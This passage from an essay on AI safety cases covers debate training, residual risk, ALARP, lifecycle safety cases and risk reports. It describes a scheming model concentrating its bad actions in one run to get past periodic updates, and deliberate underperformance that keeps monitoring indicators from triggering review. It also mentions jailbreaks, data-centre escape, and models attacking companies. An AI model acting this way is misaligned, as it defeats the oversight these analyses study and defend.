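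They still prefer this problem to proving that a model has no hidden aims, because "scheming" is hard to define and researchers can at least try to estimate missed reward. But the estimate is useful only if the reward is trustworthy. If judges favour long answers, for example, better exploration will lead the model to longer answers.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment also shows why a flat training curve is weak evidence. Both debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy was still below what training on correct answers achieved. When the researchers trained Bob separately to judge whether solutions were correct, it learned to do so well, so it had ability that the debate had not brought out. Nothing suggests that Bob was deliberately underperforming, and the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

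In a more encouraging test, Alice began with instructions to give wrong answers. Training taught her to ignore them, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction is much easier to override than an aim the model has learned.

### An average is not a limit on the worst case

A model that is honest at the end of training may change when its work changes. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing the training during deployment. The developer would use debates to assess every action the agent takes, and would update the model at regular intervals. A separately trained checker would also debate the agent's finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

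Repeated checks help less than they seem to. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing one debate, it has a 0.24% chance of passing five independent ones. But if the judge tends to miss that kind of falsehood, the paper may pass all five.

Even if everything works, continued training limits only the average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and an average of 1 in 1,000 is bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of serious harm depends on how many of them it takes:

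| Bad actions needed | Chance in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

The error rate is the same in every row. It might be acceptable if sabotage takes ten bad actions, but it is far too high if one is enough.

A scheming model would spread its errors unevenly across runs. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 bad actions, and the model could take them all in one run. Frequent updates are meant to prevent this. If the developer updates the model after every 100 actions, it could take 100 bad ones before the next correction, so preventing harm that takes ten bad actions would require an update at least every nine actions. The correction also works only if the debates expose the bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that any undetected errors are as harmful as possible, and rely on one run containing too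 few of them to cause serious harm.

They also give a formula for the total harm over T actions, compared with a perfectly aligned model. It grows no faster than

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most harm a single action can do (not the sensitivity of an argument), k is the number of actions between updates, and ε′ is the error rate left after training. Dividing by T gives the average harm per action, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second stays the same. If one action could release a dangerous model onto the internet, ρ is enormous, and no later update can undo the release.

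The agent works offline and staff reset the data centre after each run to keep ρ small and make it harder for errors in different runs to add up. Buhl and colleagues work through only research sabotage in detail, leaving malicious code and escape from the data centre for similar arguments. They accept that the case fails where a few errors could be catastrophic. One possible extension is to hold the debate before the agent acts, which would make debate a kind of guard.

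### Training scores on the road

Developers of driving networks could try a similar argument, since those networks also learn from a score. In imitation learning, a network scores well by predicting what an expert driver did. In reinforcement learning, it usually drives in a simulator and earns rewards for things such as making progress without a collision. The developer would have to show that a network with a high score drives safely, just as Buhl and colleagues have to show that a model that wins debates is honest.

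An imitation score can't show this, because a network that matches a human driver in 9,999 scenes and brakes a second too late in one will have an excellent average. The recordings also mostly show situations that a competent driver gets into. If the network drifts towards the kerb, it enters a situation that was rare in its training data, where its next mistake may be larger. SimLingo, which learned by imitating a rule-based driver, completed only 67% of its simulated test routes without an infraction.

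Reinforcement learning trains the network on the results of its own mistakes, but the network's score is only as good as the simulator and the reward. Training also depends on exploration, because a network will learn to stop for a vehicle that blocks the whole road only if the simulator includes one and the network happens to try stopping. Developers of driving systems mostly have to worry about accidental gaps in training, whereas Buhl and colleagues also have to rule out deliberate ones.

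The parts of the argument that concern deployment apply least well to driving, because a car on a public road is not a low-stakes setting. A network that plans a path ten times a second and makes one dangerous error in a million plans would make one about every 28 hours of driving, and a single error can kill. The manufacturer also can't rely on continuous training to correct such errors, because under the approach in the UN document on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn while in use.

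## A language model argued over its whole life cycle

The debate argument starts from how a developer trains a model, but safety engineers usually want an argument that runs from the first design decisions to the system's retirement. Feakins and colleagues, who found a missing argument in the cyber template, sketch such a safety case for an imaginary frontier model. It covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

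### From training data to monitoring

The top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The developer fills in the context, which might be public access or a role in running a transport network. The claim splits by hazardous event, and each event splits into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The CBRN branch runs roughly as follows:

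| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Steps taken before the main training run limit what the model can reveal | Filtered training data, and X% fewer harmful answers than earlier models gave |
| Development | Further training limits what it does reveal | X% fewer harmful answers after training on human feedback, plus a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) |
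| Deployment | Written rules and oversight limit harmful answers | More than X hours of work by human testers before a jailbreak succeeds |
| Deployment | Identity checks keep malicious users out | Tiered access, with fine-tuning only for identified organisations or researchers |
| After deployment | Monitoring detects harmful answers | An X% success rate for the monitoring |

The deceptive alignment branch has the same three stages. It relies on training that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful, interpretability tools that detect when the model recognises a test, and a second model that monitors the first. This branch is harder to begin because researchers define deceptive alignment in different ways, so the developer has to choose a definition.

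This layout, like Wayve's stage-by-stage framework, makes a neglected stage easy to notice. It is more informative about the model than Wayve's because its rows list controls that change what the model does or who can use it, rather than staff qualifications.

### What each control is worth

Every X in the table is a blank for the developer to fill in. Suppose a developer finds that filtering removes 80% of harmful answers, further training 90%, the written rules 95% and monitoring 50%, each measured by itself. If the four controls fail independently, the share of harmful answers that remains is

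0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. But if the same unusual requests defeat all four, as many as 1 in 20 could remain, which is 100 times more. Nothing in the diagram tells an assessor which figure is closer to the truth.

Real results would be harder to combine because they come in different units, with a percentage of answers in one row and hours of testing in another. Clymer and colleagues' safeguards case used a formula to convert testers' time into expected harm, and this case would need something similar.

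To find out what one control adds to the others, testers could attack the model with every control on, then switch that one off and attack again. This works for identity checks and monitors, but data filtering can't be switched off in a trained model because its effects are spread through the network's weights. The developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Comparing the model with earlier ones costs much less, but a new model usually differs from its predecessors in many other ways, any of which could explain the fall in harmful answers.

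Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction has a related weakness. They treat the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an implicit argument that a developer can cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, so those figures don't show how far the risk fell in ordinary use.

### Accepting what remains

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. Whatever is left is the residual risk, and a named person or organisation, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it.

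Feakins and colleagues apply this to CBRN knowledge. A model acquires this knowledge from its training data, which is too extensive for the developer to remove every trace of the subject. The developer trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach its models written principles. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as the model flattering users more because of the feedback training.

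Engineers record these decisions in a hazard log, which lists each hazard and the actions needed to deal with it. The log is especially useful to an assessor if engineers start it early, when they have less reason to play down a problem than they will a week before release. If the system is a single learned model, though, they would have to reopen most entries after each round of retraining.

In the UK, the usual test for residual risk is whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk owner may decline a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. One way to write this is

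C > g × Δp × S

where C is the cost of the measure, Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm, S is the size of the loss, and g is a factor above 1 that favours safety. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of a £2 billion accident by one in a million, and g is 10. The right-hand side is £20,000, so the owner could decline the measure if it cost £50,000 but not if it cost £5,000.

ALARP can justify deploying a system that might cause an existential catastrophe only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of such a catastrophe would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the difficulty, because an owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But under the inequality, if S is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate, so the developer has to adopt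 every measure that lowers the probability at all, including not building the model.

A fixed limit on the probability avoids the infinity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes a sample safety case in which a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more. But this limit treats 1,000 deaths and human extinction alike. It is also far too low to confirm by testing, since the 3/p rule would require 30 million years of operation without such an event.

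ALARP leaves room for disagreement even where the losses are finite and the technology is familiar. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same industrial installation, and operators who ask for clarity sometimes learn that only a court can decide. Inspectors of frontier models would have much less experience.

### The comparison with aircraft engines

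Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice behind it. They complain that these researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and they object in particular to calling a model safe because testers found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many.

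They also see a problem with the reasons for using safety cases at all. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI partly because other dangerous industries use them. If those industries' methods don't carry over, their experience is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

The complaint fits inability arguments well. It fits the debate sketch less well, because that case rests mostly on training, which continues after release. The comparison with engines also assumes knowledge that AI developers don't have. An engineer can calculate whether a fan blade will survive a bird strike and then confirm the answer with a test, but nobody can calculate how much dangerous knowledge a model will retain after a given amount of filtering. The developer therefore filters the data and tests the model, which is why most of the evidence in the York researchers' own CBRN branch consists of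 test results.

Careful development can still make a test without failures more convincing. Records from every stage could supply some of the prior evidence that the reliability formula counts as B extra hours, although the York case gives no way to estimate B.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, whose lead author, Marie Buhl, also led the debate sketch, says that a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, and that a statement about the quality of the design or testing is no substitute. This is a good answer to anyone who would accept a sound process as proof. But the paper also recommends that development teams use safety cases throughout a system's life, so its position is closer to the York critics' than their criticism suggests. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

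*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that a model is safe and keep the voluntary safety commitments many have made. It discusses separate cases for different stages, such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up a process whose stages affect one another. But a board that has to approve a training run needs an argument before the model exists. A later case could include the earlier one's assumptions, such as that filtering removed most of the dangerous material, and check them against the finished model.

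The two groups also disagree about company culture. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton's paper implies that arguments from an organisation's culture and training are relevant only to less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable. The incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies support this view, because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Although good culture could not show that such a model is safe, poor organisation can invalidate a safety case that otherwise looks sound.

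### The system around the model

A safety case that covers only the model would miss such a configuration error. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues about the whole system in its setting. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as the privacy users lose when a developer checks their identity. An integrated case joins technical and social evidence in one traceable argument. A grounded case builds on established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

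If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, the system includes the doctor who reads the summary, the time she has to check it against the notes, and the procedure for reporting a mistake. The hospital can write requirements for each of these and test them separately, even though the model itself has no parts that can be treated this way. This approach is harder to apply to a model that anyone can use, because its setting includes every purpose its users may have.

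Settings also change after release. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars, in which engineers tie claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. A reading beyond the threshold triggers a review of the claim. The paper demonstrates the method on the cyber template. A claim in that template might be that the model scores below the apprentices' 40% on a set of exercises. If a new tool raises the model's score from 30% to 42%, software can flag the claim and everything that depends on it, and alert the people who decide whether to keep the model available.

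The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* has a simpler trigger. It allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. The developer has to write a new case once either allowance runs out. Elapsed time and computing power are hard to misread, but neither would reveal a new tool that delivers two years of improvement in a month.

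An indicator can also be falsely reassuring. If a model deliberately underperforms on the exercises, its score stays at 30% and no review takes place. Indicators can show which claims a new tool affects, but retraining may affect almost every claim, so the developer would have to measure every indicator again before knowing which claims still hold.

### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that safety cases should be the main way for companies to be open about risk. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes a report that collects the important evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and risks that the evidence can't rule out. It would not have to conclude that the company's models are safe, or even state a level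 of risk.

His main worry is that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, especially if the company would release the model anyway. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt put the chance that companies would produce such cases below 20%.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and safety cases*, recalls that the aircraft's safety case had generated a great deal of paperwork concluding that it was safe, but had missed obvious risks. The inquiry he led into the accident criticised a culture of "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

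Greenblatt's post also gives the best argument against his proposal, that the developer should bear the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a risk report may contain no compelling evidence of danger, and readers may take that as permission to continue. Under a safety case, the same lack of evidence counts against release. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects that requiring safety cases would produce bad ones and doubts that a bad one would be enough to stop a company. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

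Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, since a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That answers his complaint about evidence but not his complaint about incentives, because a company that intends to release its model has reason to play down problems in a hazard log as well as in a safety case. Outside reviewers with enough access to find what the company left out would help with either document. Greenblatt asks for such reviewers and wants them to say whether the company's redactions hide important evidence, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

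Anthropic's practice has moved towards his compromise. Its risk reports collect evidence of misbehaviour, but they also contain claims and arguments that the risk is low. The first report, from February 2026, was 104 pages long. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz proposes that future reports add a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission. The York safety case has a similar gap. Its diagram includes a place for the developer to state its confidence that the list of hazardous events is complete, but the worked example lists only two events.
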